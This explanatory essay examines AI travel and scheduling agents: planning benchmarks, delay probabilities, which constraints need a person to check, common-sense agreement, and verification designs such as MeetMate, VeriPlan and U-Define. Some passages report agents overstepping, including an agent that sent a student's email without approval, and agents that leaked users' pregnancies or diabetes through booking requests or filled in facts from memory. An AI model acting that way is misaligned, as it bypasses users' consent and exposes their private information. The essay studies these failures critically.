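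By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 61.5% on the leaderboard for Qwen's *DeepPlanning*. Its average scores for common sense and for meeting the user's requests were both slightly below GPT-5.2's, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer trips. That is better for travellers, since a plan with one serious mistake may be as useless as one with four.

DeepPlanning's instructions also give the agent many of the scoring rules, including how long meals should last and that nobody can "teleport" between places. The test therefore measures how well agents follow rules they have mostly been given, and is much weaker evidence of whether they could have identified those rules themselves.

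WorldTravel has 150 trips with more than 15 constraints each on average. Many of the constraints affect one another. For example, a fixed entry time at one museum restricts everything else that day. GPT-5.2 produced a feasible schedule for 32.67% of the trips when the tools returned text and 19.33% when they returned screenshots of booking pages. People with graduate-level education scored 77.86% on a sample of 30 trips.

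Feasibility collapsed as the number of timing constraints grew. Averaged across the models working from text, the results were:

| Timing constraints | Feasible schedules |
|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% |
| 12 or more | 3.1% |

This drop is larger than independent errors would produce. If every constraint had the same independent chance of failing, the success rate would fall only from 36.3% at six or seven constraints to about 20% at ten or eleven. The extra constraints presumably make the others harder to satisfy.

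For the 30 trips with the most fixed entry times, Wang and colleagues gave the models a structured list of every opening hour, travel time and other timing value, but this did not help much. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 36.67% of cases both with and without the list. A few lines of code can check a schedule against these constraints, but the models struggled to construct a schedule that passed. When all the values are known, a solver looks well suited to constructing one.

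*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds requests that have no solution. Of its 800 tasks, 267 are provably infeasible, divided equally among three causes: the user names something that does not exist, a required direct flight is missing, or the budget is below the lowest possible cost. An agent gets credit on these tasks only if it refuses and gives the right cause. Code, not a language model, checks the answers against an invented but consistent database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars.

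GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible requests but found a fully acceptable plan for only 46.2% of the 533 possible ones, where the median among the 15 models tested was 6.6%. The proofs of impossibility hold because the database contains every option that exists in the test, just as McCarthy's river puzzle contains everything that exists in its world. In real travel planning, a missing flight might only mean that the agent has not searched the right airline's site.

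TREK also uses code to check user constraints. Each of 13 types of traveller, such as "with children" or "disabled traveler", has a list of suitable facilities, and the code tests whether the bookings include one from the list. GPT-5.6 passed this check on only 46.3% of the tasks where it applied, compared with at least 86.7% on every other check.

But this only checks for a category of traveller, and a hotel can have a facility on the list without having the one that a particular disabled traveller needs. An earlier version of the test also banned 19 combinations of traveller types that people had written down as incompatible. Qi and colleagues dropped these false constraints after an audit found that thousands of places suited both types in each pair, and that several of the bans reflected stereotypes about age or disability.

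All these results date from August 2026 or earlier. Newer models probably do better, since the score on DeepPlanning rose from 35.0% to 61.5% in about two months.

### When a correct lookup misleads

DeepPlanning instructs the agent to "completely trust the query results". This is reasonable in the test because the scoring code relies on the same database. Outside the test, an agent can accurately copy a wrong value from its source. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their solver system cannot recognise incorrect information in its database.

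VeriTrip is closer to ordinary web searching. Its agents work from 8,210 saved documents, including outdated and contradictory reviews that Xu and colleagues deliberately kept. Code then compares details such as train numbers, departure times and hotel names with a hidden set of facts that people checked against the documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, with 68.6% of details correct on the complex trips.

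It isn't clear how many of the errors came from misleading documents. When Xu and colleagues removed those about attractions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52.65% to 56.12%, and GPT-4o mini's rose by less than two percentage points. However, another of their tables gives 56.12% for GPT-4o in what appears to be the same set-up with those documents still in place. Agents also filled in details from memory when a search failed, which may be a bigger problem.

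VeriTrip also cannot measure how quickly a correct fact goes out of date, because its documents and hidden answers come from the same period. Xu and colleagues warn that their findings do not extend to changing prices or tickets that sell out. An agent that found seats available earlier in the day should therefore check again before it pays.

Some values are accurate but aren't quite what the check needs. For example, a museum's website may correctly list its opening hours as 9:00 to 18:00, while visitors report waiting half an hour in the security queue. In WorldTravel, Wang and colleagues recorded both and treated the queue as a fixed 30 minutes. They left out random delays so that each plan would be clearly feasible or infeasible.

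Queues and journeys vary in length, so a travel time is a distribution, meaning a range of possible values with a probability for each. Let T be the time a journey takes and a the time the plan allows for it. A simple rule checks whether a is at least the listed time, but the traveller needs to know P(T ≤ a), the probability that the allowance will be enough. If the listed time is the median, a plan that allows exactly that much will pass the rule even though the traveller will be late about half the time.

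The risk grows with each leg of a trip. Suppose a traveller takes a train, a flight and a bus, and each has a 90% chance of running on time, independently of the others. The chance that all three do so is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73%. A checker that looks at one leg at a time and accepts anything with a 90% chance would approve all three, yet more than a quarter of such trips would include a delay. For the whole trip to have a 90% chance of running on time, each leg would need about 96.5%. With ten legs at 90% each, the chance falls to 35%.

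Delays are often not independent, since one snowstorm can hold up the train, the flight and the bus. If each leg has a 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all three are on time can range from 70%, if no two delays ever coincide, to 90%, if the delays always happen together. A delay also matters only if it breaks something later in the plan, so a twenty-minute delay may be harmless before a two-hour connection but make the traveler miss a ten-minute one.

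In the example of James's delayed flight, the luggage, the rental car and the drive leave him no time to spare before the dinner. If each step had an independent 90% chance of taking no longer than planned, all three would go to plan about 73% of the time. His chance of being on time would be somewhat higher, because a quick rental could make up for slow luggage.

With enough records of past journeys, software could estimate the probability that the plan gets James home by 6:00 and check whether it meets a minimum, such as 95%, but Sarah would have to choose that minimum.

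## Which constraints need a person, and why?

A constraint can need a person for at least five reasons, and better data removes only some of them. For example, an agent can't look up what risk of a late dinner Sarah will accept, because she hasn't decided yet.

### Five reasons to ask

Suppose Priya asks an agent to plan a weekend by the sea for herself and four old friends.

People know some of the facts that the software needs but haven't recorded them. For example, everyone in the group knows that Dan and Lucy fell out at a wedding and would hate to share a car for three hours. The same is true of the trouble between Sarah and Grandma in the kitchen.

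Some preferences don't exist until a person sees the options. If the agent asks Priya on Monday whether she would rather stay near the station or the beach, she may truthfully answer that she doesn't mind, then see photographs of both cottages on Tuesday and prefer one. Even a complete record of her opinions up to Monday would not contain that preference.

Other matters are Priya's to decide, such as whether the friends split the cost equally when one of them earns much less. The agent might guess correctly that she wants an equal split, but she could still be angry if it sent four payment requests without asking her.

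A constraint may also concern someone outside the conversation. Tom can't manage the steep path to the beach cottage after his knee operation, but he has never spoken to the agent, and Priya hasn't seen him since the operation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists a related open problem, which is whose consent should count when an agent's action affects bystanders who never used it.

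Finally, the data may exist but be private. Lucy told Priya in phone messages that she is eight weeks pregnant, which is a good reason to leave the wine tasting out of the plan, but she didn't share that news with a travel planner.

### Why a correct guess may not be enough

An agent may still need its user's permission when it has correctly guessed a missing fact, although the case for asking is weakest then. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should check with their users, treats asking for a missing fact and asking for permission as separate responses.

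*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports a study of 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it. Most of the students rated the email adequate or good, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without checking. They rated how much they wanted the agent to seek approval first, and the average was 4.65 out of 5 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task.

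Poor quality may explain part of the complaint, since the email task also had the lowest success rating of the five. But one student had told the agent to send the email and still wanted to see it first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The student seems to have wanted this both because the decision was theirs and because they couldn't know what to change until they had read a draft.

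In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) distinguishes several reasons people want an outcome to depend on their own choice. One is predictive, because a diner who picks from the menu will probably get something she likes. Another is that a choice can carry meaning. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be better at picking something she likes. A third is symbolic, because taking a choice away from someone can imply that they are not competent to make it. *The concise argument*, an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, describes an attempt to apply the symbolic reason to healthcare.

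A good enough model of Priya's tastes would remove the predictive reason but not the other two, which matter much more for an anniversary present than for a train seat.

### How far people agree about common sense

If everyone shared the same common sense, an agent could fill in many user constraints without asking anyone. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania tested whether people do share it in a 2024 paper. They collected 4,407 claims that somebody had treated as obvious and recruited 2,046 people online to rate them. According to *Commonsensicality*, an article from the researchers' laboratory, CSSLab, each person saw 50 claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

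Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides on the paper, gives the formulas. If p is the share of people who agree with a claim, then its consensus c and its overall score m are

$$c = 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|, \qquad m = \sqrt{a\,c}$$

where a, for awareness, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority view. Consensus is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 of them predicted that most others would agree. That gives a consensus of 73%, an awareness of 95% and a score of 83%.

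Scores were highest for plain statements of fact about the physical world and lower for claims about society, philosophy or religion. Whiting and Watts then looked for groups who shared whole sets of beliefs. In a sample of 50 claims, the largest group that gave the same responses to the same quarter of the claims made up about 8% of people. For half of the claims, that share was close to zero.

Nobody had rated all the claims, so a statistical model filled in most of the answers. According to Liu, the researchers thought this made agreement look higher than it is. But people could agree more about a holiday plan than these figures suggest, because the full collection includes 668 claims from political campaign emails and 709 aphorisms, which are much more contentious than most of what goes into such a plan, like the need for five beds in the cottage for Priya's group.

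Customs also vary by place. *Common to Whom?* (2026) compares everyday practices in five regions of India. The regions agreed on only 52 (39.4%) of the 132 questions for which each had a clear answer. Agreement was highest on traffic and transport and lowest on festivals and rituals, so a planner that assumes a single set of "Indian customs" is more likely to be right about a bus journey than about a wedding.

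### Models and common sense

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) tested how well 35 models know what most people think, using the same claims and questions. Twenty-five of them scored below the median person at agreeing with the majority and predicting its view. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people.

The researchers also compared how commonsensical each claim was to people and to a population simulated from each model's answers. The best models' scores correlated at 0.43 with the human scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60 with each other. That figure is low partly because each half had only about a dozen ratings per claim, so using it as the benchmark probably understates how far the models fell short of matching human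 judgment.

Most of the 35 models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But larger and more popular models did not reliably do better than the others in this test, and GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.13.

Models also seem to underestimate how much customs differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with survey data on 15 behaviours and finds that they understate the differences between societies by more than half. An agent with this bias would tend to apply one country's manners in another, which would probably produce false constraints.

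### Can one person answer for everybody?

Chang and Geng wanted someone to check whether a model's common sense is widely shared around Boston. Even if it is, the people at one table may not all share it.

One of the claims in the Pennsylvania data is that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic. Everyone who rated it thought that most other people would agree, and they were right, since 89% did. Now suppose that 89% of people would be happy with some feature of a dinner, and an agent asks one of eight guests to confirm it for the table. If the guests' views are independent, the chance that the other seven are all happy with it is

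$$0.89^7 \approx 0.44$$

So the guest who is right about most people can still be wrong about the table as a whole more often than not. The figure would be higher for friends and relatives, because they tend to resemble each other. They also know each other, and Sarah can surely predict her mother better than one internet stranger can predict another.

Knowledge at Wharton reports that age, education and political leaning had no significant influence on how closely a person's common sense matched other people's, so these traits may not help the agent choose a representative guest to ask. People with more social perceptiveness, the ability to understand what others are thinking, did match others more closely. A relative who knows which guests aren't speaking to each other is therefore probably a better source than whoever happens to be holding the phone.

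Who can confirm a constraint depends on the constraint. In a plan for a group dinner, anyone can confirm that the restaurant opens at six, and a host who is paying can confirm the budget. But an allergy or a flight of stairs can ruin the evening for a single guest, so the agent needs an answer from each person who might be affected.

### What an agent can learn without asking

The opposing case is that people's past behavior already answers many of these questions, and that asking them again every time would also be a failure. Agents can now read calendars, messages and past bookings, and they keep a memory of earlier conversations. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cappuccino when several apps could supply one. The user's past orders are a sensible guide to which app to use. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) describes an agent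 that searches a user's history for preferences relevant to the current task and converts them into constraints.

Shao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Travel Solver*, apply the idea to whole trips. They took 1,155 of the most active reviewers in a set of Google reviews and gave each one a TravelPlanner-style request. For each traveller, a language model reads up to 25 substantial reviews and extracts likes and dislikes, such as "historical significance" or "minimal parking". It keeps the top five of each. Every attraction then gets a score:

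$$s = 10 \times (\text{liked features present}) + 20 \times (\text{disliked features absent})$$

A solver searches for a plan that obeys the stated and commonsense constraints while keeping the cost low and the total score high. Its plans met all those constraints for 96.6% of 1,000 test requests, compared with 0.4% when GPT-4o planned directly.

That is a strong result for feasibility, but none of those checks covers the traveller's tastes. To judge personalisation, Shao and colleagues had another language model compare pairs of plans against a profile derived from the same reviews. If the first model misread a review, the judge would favour a plan that matched the mistake. They acknowledge that human evaluation is still essential and that sparse reviews can misrepresent a traveller's tastes. Most people have written far fewer reviews than the travellers in this test.

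The formula also includes decisions that nobody asked the travellers about. The solver subtracts the total score from the cost in dollars, so one liked feature is worth $10 and avoiding one disliked feature is worth $20. Because an extra attraction can never lower the total score, the formula favours scheduling the maximum of three a day, even for someone who would rather spend the afternoon in a café. The system also discards comments about crowds as temporary, although some people hate crowds wherever they go.

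### How well models predict one person

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations, then predicted their other answers. The predictions were 66.9% accurate when the system had no history for the person and 85.1% accurate overall. When the system answered only if it was confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it made no prediction for 74.1% of cases. An agent that used the confident predictions and asked about the rest would still spare people about a quarter of the questions.

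Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared them with the real people on 164 new outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 62.9% for random answers. For a typical question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20.

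Earlier work had reported that twins were 85% or 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how such figures can coexist with poor knowledge of the individual. They split the answer x that person p gives to question i into four parts:

$$x_{pi} = \mu_i + g_p + h_{pi} + e_{pi}$$

Here μ is the average answer to the question, g is the person's general tendency to answer high or low, h is what is particular to this person on this question, and e is whatever changes when they answer again. A model can look accurate by predicting μ for everyone. But an agent that plans for Priya mostly needs h, such as that she likes jazz more than most people do and likes cilantro less.

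The researchers estimated the sizes from a survey that asked people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart:

| Part of a person's difference from the average answer | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| General tendency (g) | 6.4% |
| Particular to the person and question (h) | 54.8% |
| Changes between occasions (e) | 38.8% |

The language model recovered about a tenth of h, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. A richer description, fine-tuning, and newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro all left most of h unrecovered.

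Much of the disagreement between the studies probably arises because past behaviour is a good guide to repeated choices, such as coffee orders or permission to share a phone number, but a general profile is much less useful for a new question. For example, an agent can use Priya's hundred cappuccinos to predict her next coffee order, but they are almost no help in predicting which friend she would put in the box room.

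Some of the 38.8% that changed within weeks must be due to carelessness or mood, but some may come from people who had no settled view and made one up when asked. More data about the past would not help with those people.

### What the inferences give away

An agent that correctly infers a private fact then has to act on it, often by writing to somebody. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what those messages reveal. They gave five models the memories of invented users, including three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as a pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. Each model then answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. A separate model read only the reply and made at most three guesses about the sender.

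The researchers counted only tasks that the agent could complete without using the sensitive records. They also subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the memory contained no such records. These are the results when the instructions told the models not to overshare:

| Model | Reply names the attribute | Reader can infer the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
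| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

In one example, an agent books a hotel for a user with diabetes and requests a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The agent never mentions diabetes, but the travel coordinator at the user's workplace can infer it from these requests. Requests for fully cooked food, non-alcoholic drinks and an aisle seat revealed pregnancies in the same way. Deleting the name of the condition from GPT-6.1-Sol's memory made almost no difference, because the remaining details led to the same requests.

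The percentages are a worst case in two respects. Huang and colleagues generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute. They also instructed the guessing model to look for secrets, which most hotel clerks would not be doing. Still, the agents did what the opposing case recommends, which is to find an unstated need in the user's data and plan around it. The inferred constraint could pass its truth check and the booking could pass its plan check, but the user would still have lost privacy that nobody can restore.

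Better wording can prevent some leaks. For example, the agent could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without saying why. When a reply might still reveal something, Huang and colleagues recommend that the agent explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending it. The check then needs a person, even though the data had seemed to make that unnecessary.

### What better data leaves for people to do

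| Why the constraint needs a person | What better data access changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has recorded the fact | Removes the reason wherever a message, booking or sensor captures the fact | Things people avoid writing down, such as a quarrel |
| The preference has not formed | Helps with choices the person makes repeatedly | New choices, once the real options are visible |
| The decision is theirs | Lets the agent make a better proposal | Permission |
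| It concerns someone absent | May supply the fact | That person's own answer, and their consent |
| The data are private | Makes the problem worse | Deciding who may learn what |

An agent doesn't need to ask for permission every time. Priya can tell it once that it may always book her an aisle seat, and it then needs to ask again only if something unusual happens. But she has to give that permission herself, and she can't give it on Lucy's behalf.

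Samira's birthday dinner shows that an agent may not need to know the reason for a constraint. The agent could have found out that she had stopped drinking by reading her messages to the two colleagues she told. But if it had then dropped the wine bar and told the organiser why, it would have revealed her news in order to fix the booking. If it had instead sent Samira a shortlist of three restaurants, she could have picked one without explaining anything.

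## How do planning systems decide who checks what?

Chang sorted the Thanksgiving constraints himself. A planner with thousands of users needs a built-in way to decide which constraints go to software, which go to a person, and what to do with those that suit neither.

### Can the scheduler code it?

An early design, described in *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023), began with a diary study in which 64 employees of a large technology company recorded the meetings they scheduled in a week. Their first requests omitted the meeting's length 57% of the time, and their calendars omitted relevant facts. One employee had planned to be out of the office but never entered it, and another knew that the working hours in a colleague's calendar were wrong.

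The researchers then built MeetMate, a chat-based scheduler. The organiser enters the attendees and meeting length in a form and gets a suggested time. They can object to it, for example by typing "not before 11", and a language model turns the objection into a constraint.

Before MeetMate adds that constraint, an "information checker", which is another call to a language model, checks whether the scheduler can handle it. The prompt lists the available data and functions, such as the attendees' names and their free and busy times. The model has to decide whether these are enough to write the constraint as code, answer yes or no, and give a reason. For "Meet in a conference room", the example answer is no, because the scheduler has no access to room bookings.

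After a yes, a model writes the constraint as a function f_i, which returns 1 for a meeting time that satisfies it and 0 for one that doesn't. MeetMate then chooses the time

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_i w_i f_i(t)$$

which is the time t with the highest total weight of satisfied constraints, where w_i is the weight of constraint i.

When MeetMate lacks the information to check a constraint, it sends the reason to the component that runs the chat, which can ask the organiser for what is missing. If she wants to meet "before I leave for vacation", it can ask when she leaves, and the constraint becomes a comparison of two dates. If she wants a sunny day, MeetMate can only tell her that it has no weather data. She can then look up the forecast and name a day.

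The weak point is the yes-or-no answer about whether the system has the data to handle a constraint. On constraints taken from the diaries and shortened beforehand, GPT-3 answered correctly 81.8% of the time and GPT-4 79.8%. In a trial with 10 people, one asked to meet between 2 and 3 because it was sunny in Seattle. The checker refused because it had no weather data, although it needed only the time. A wrong yes is probably worse, because a model then writes code for a constraint it has no data on. Lawless and colleagues don't report how many errors were of each kind. Current models would presumably make fewer of both.

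Even after a correct yes, MeetMate would accept the colleague's wrong working hours and pass every meeting that fitted them.

MeetMate separately estimates how important each constraint is from the organiser's wording. In one example, the same constraint ranks first if the organiser says "need" and fourth if the organiser says "if possible". Most later designs sort mainly by importance and give less weight to where the facts come from.

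### Critics with and without a veto

A plan must satisfy its hard constraints to count as valid, while soft constraints are ones it should satisfy but may break. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) builds this distinction into a general design in which a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics tests it. Hard critics use code, simulators or formal models to check constraints such as timing and resources. Soft critics, which may be language models, check for style and the user's preferences, among other things. The model revises the plan using the critics' feedback until it passes every hard check.

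In this design, an expert works with the model once per domain to write down the rules that the hard critics will apply, and the user helps complete the request once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the cycle of criticism and revision because taking part would use too much of their time, and because a person who keeps prompting the model may end up supplying the answer. Questioners did this for Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading their body language. Chang's manual feedback during the dinner experiments is open to the same objection.

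Designers and experts decide in advance who checks what. If a constraint has no critic, nothing checks it, and a plan that violates it can still count as valid. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a language model, with light human supervision, could list the types of critic a trip needs.

There is better evidence that models can write the critics' code. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight critics for TravelPlanner that needed only minor corrections, but the prompt described what each critic was for. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) used the benchmarks' own code as the critics, so the critics covered every constraint that counted towards the score.

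The title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper is out of date, since models now plan much better than they did in 2024. The design doesn't depend on the title's claim, because even a good planner can benefit from an independent check. *ATLAS* (2025) keeps the cycle but doesn't sort the constraints. A single agent tests them all and judges the plan valid, invalid or impossible to fix.

### Model checking on a small plan

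One way to build a hard critic is model checking, which tests whether every situation a plan can lead to obeys a set of formal rules. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that resembles McCarthy's river puzzle. A counsellor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. One relative is in conflict with the other two, so the counsellor can't leave him alone with either.

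Each situation is a state, which here means a record of who is in which room. The rules use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. **G** means "in every state", **F** means "now or in some later state", and ¬ means "not". The counsellor's rules are

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg a, \qquad \mathbf{G}\,\neg b, \qquad \mathbf{F}\,c$$

where a means that Ben and Rosa are in a room without the counsellor, b means the same for Ben and Carl, and c means that everyone has reached the counselling room. Suppose a language model proposes to take Ben first, then Rosa, then Carl.

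| State | Counsellor's move | Waiting room | Counselling room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | Counsellor, Rosa, Ben, Carl | Nobody |
| 1 | Escorts Ben | Rosa, Carl | Counsellor, Ben |
| 2 | Returns alone | Counsellor, Rosa, Carl | Ben |
| 3 | Escorts Rosa | Carl | Counsellor, Rosa, Ben |
| 4 | Returns alone | Counsellor, Carl | **Rosa, Ben** |
| 5 | Escorts Carl | Nobody | Counsellor, Rosa, Ben, Carl |

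The plan reaches its goal and never leaves Ben with Carl, but state 4 breaks the first rule. The model checker reports the broken rule, and the language model writes another plan. In a plan that works, the counsellor takes Ben back with her at state 4, leaves him in the waiting room while she escorts Carl, and fetches him last. One person who tried VeriPlan said they had never thought of bringing somebody back.

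This plan has only one sequence of states. If a plan has branches, such as what to do if Carl arrives late, the model checker follows all of them, so a pass amounts to a proof. But the number of states can grow very quickly. Four people in two rooms can be arranged in 16 ways, and each extra person doubles that. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that this kind of check becomes intractable as plans get longer and involve more kinds of event.

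As with a solver, the guarantee doesn't cover missing rules. If Rosa and Carl aren't speaking either and nobody mentioned it, the corrected plan would still pass.

### VeriPlan's sliders

VeriPlan lets the user decide how strict each rule is. Its rule translator uses a set of language model calls to pick out the constraints in the user's request. It matches each constraint to a template for a type of timing rule, such as a fixed time or a required order, and writes it in linear temporal logic (LTL). It then translates the rule back into plain language. The user ticks the rules that are right and can ask for the rest to be translated again.

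VeriPlan's translator has to choose from its templates even if none of them fits, so it may turn a constraint into a different rule. The user has to notice the error. If she leaves the rule unticked, VeriPlan doesn't check it.

VeriPlan sends every ticked rule to the same model checker, and a slider sets how strictly it enforces each rule. The plan must obey a rule set to 100%, but it may break one with a lower setting, in which case VeriPlan warns the user. VeriPlan also draws a weighted sample of the rules for each check. Rules with lower settings are less likely to be included, so they can go unchecked. Four of the 12 people in the user study said they weren't sure what the percentages did.

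The sliders may also let people relax rules they have no authority to relax. In the researchers' walkthrough, after the counsellor's first few attempts fail, she turns the rule about escorting one person at a time down to 50% because she might be able to take two together. But that rule is part of the hospital's safety protocol, so she probably has no authority to relax it.

The study compared the full system with versions that lacked the sliders, the translator or all three features. Participants rated the full system higher than a language model alone for performance (p = 0.001), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equally good. Removing the translator significantly lowered all three ratings, while removing the sliders significantly lowered only usefulness (p = 0.047).

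Being able to correct the rules therefore seems to have mattered most. Without the translator, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because they could see the rules were wrong but couldn't fix them. These ratings are all opinions, though, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many plans were correct.

### U-Define's two categories

*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, replaces the sliders with a simpler choice. The user types each constraint and marks it as hard or soft. For a family trip to Venice, taking diabetes medication after meals might be a hard constraint and a relaxing pace a soft one. A model checker verifies the hard constraints. A language model judges the soft ones, giving each plan one to five stars and an explanation of the rating.

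In the first study, 12 people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the system. The table compares the full version with the other three.

| Full version compared with | Performance rating | Usefulness rating | Satisfaction rating | Rounds of fixing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither type of constraint | Higher (p = 0.004) | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.005) | Fewer (p < 0.001) |
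| Soft constraints only | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | Fewer (p = 0.018) |
| Hard constraints only | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.007) | Higher (p = 0.041) | More (p < 0.001) |

The ratings are better evidence for the soft constraints than for the model checker. Adding the checker to a version with soft constraints didn't significantly change any rating, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. Lee and colleagues interpret the fewer rounds of fixing as a sign of efficiency, and participants said that the hard constraints saved them from checking plans by hand. However, each model check took about three minutes of a 15-minute session, so people who used it had less time to fix anything.

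Both checkers disappointed people in ways that follow from the design. One participant asked how a plan that broke hard rules could get five stars. The judge rated only the soft constraints, so five stars may have been a fair rating of those. Six participants were especially frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation, because they had expected a guarantee that hard rules would be met.

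That guarantee depends on language models translating both the rule and the plan correctly. For 36 rules from the study, the translations were on average 83% similar to versions the researchers wrote. This figure measures matching text, not the share of rules translated correctly. One rule required that the cook get a snack during the cooking, but its translation required only that somebody hand over a snack at some point, so a plan that gave the cook a snack after dinner could pass.

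In the second study, six professionals planned tasks from their own jobs, such as a graduation ceremony and a bathroom renovation. They relied mostly on hard constraints and often left the soft ones blank. Many of their hard constraints, such as a $3,500 budget and a month-long permit approval, didn't suit LTL, which expresses the order of events well but arithmetic poorly. U-Define sent these to the model checker anyway, and its checks failed more often than in the first study.

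A budget is one of the easiest constraints for software to check, since a program only has to add up the prices. U-Define had trouble with budgets because it chose the checker by how strict the constraint was, regardless of what kind of calculation the check required. Lee and colleagues recommend telling users which part of a rule the model checker could not prove. Sending sums to a calculator would also help.

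### Google's planner doesn't ask

*Optimizing LLM-based trip planning* (Zhai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a Google system that sorts constraints by whether they are quantitative. A Gemini model drafts an itinerary, using what it has learned about typical human preferences, such as the best time of day for a scenic view. The system then collects opening hours, travel times and some substitute activities, and an algorithm repairs the draft.

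The algorithm first considers possible sets of activities for a single day. It finds the best schedule for each set and scores that schedule by how closely it follows the draft and whether it fits the opening hours and travel times. An impossible schedule scores zero. The algorithm then swaps activities between days as long as the total score rises. In one example, the draft includes a visit to a science museum after closing time, and the algorithm moves it to an earlier slot on another day.

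The model's draft also helps the system meet the user's preferences. When asked for lesser-known museums in New York and to avoid crowds, the full system suggested places such as the New York Transit Museum, but without the draft its itinerary included the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Guggenheim. *ROAM* (2026) similarly uses a model to interpret the request and an optimiser to enforce opening hours and travel times.

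Google's designers decided what the model and the algorithm each handle for every user, and the method has no step for asking the traveller anything. Suppose she has a bad knee and doesn't mention it. That isn't a typical preference, so nothing prompts the model to allow for it, and the opening hours and travel times that the algorithm uses don't reflect it. If the draft includes a tower with 200 steps, the algorithm will keep it if it can, because it is designed to stay close to the draft.

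The case for not asking the user is that these are only suggestions, which the user can ignore. Not asking would be a much worse policy for an agent that books tickets. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), Sun, Cao and colleagues interviewed nine human travel agents and eight travellers who tried two AI tools in 2024. The tools tended to go straight to an itinerary, while the travel agents probed for preferences first.

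Since January, users of AI Mode in Google Search have been able to let it draw on their Gmail and Photos as another source of preferences, according to Android Authority's *Google Search now knows what you did last summer* (2026). Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* gives the example of suggesting an ice cream parlour to a family because their photos include many ice-cream selfies. This inferred preference is more personal than a typical one, but it is still a guess that nobody in the family has confirmed.

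### Why hard or soft doesn't settle who should check

A planning system can sort constraints by how much it matters if the plan breaks them (hard or soft) and by what is needed to check whether they are true (data or a person). The two distinctions often overlap, because many hard constraints are facts, such as closing times, and many soft ones are tastes. But a system that uses one distinction in place of the other will send some constraints to the wrong checker.

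An allergy is a hard constraint, but the person who has it usually has to disclose it. The counsellor's rule about Ben is also hard, and probably no database lists who can't be left alone with him. By contrast, a preference for a scenic route is soft, but software can estimate how scenic a road is from maps, photographs and reviews. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey, lists opening hours, budgets and accessibility requirements as hard constraints on a trip. An agent can look up the opening hours, but the traveller has to tell it their budget and accessibility requirements.

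| | Data can establish or estimate it | A person has to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | The museum must be open when the group arrives. **Checker:** code that compares the timetable with current opening hours | A guest has a nut allergy. **Checker:** the guest confirms the allergy, then the restaurant confirms that the meal is safe |
| **Soft** | The drive should be scenic. **Checker:** a score based on maps and reviews, or a model judge | Grandma would like Michael to collect her. **Checker:** Grandma or someone who knows her well, then code that looks up the driver in the plan |

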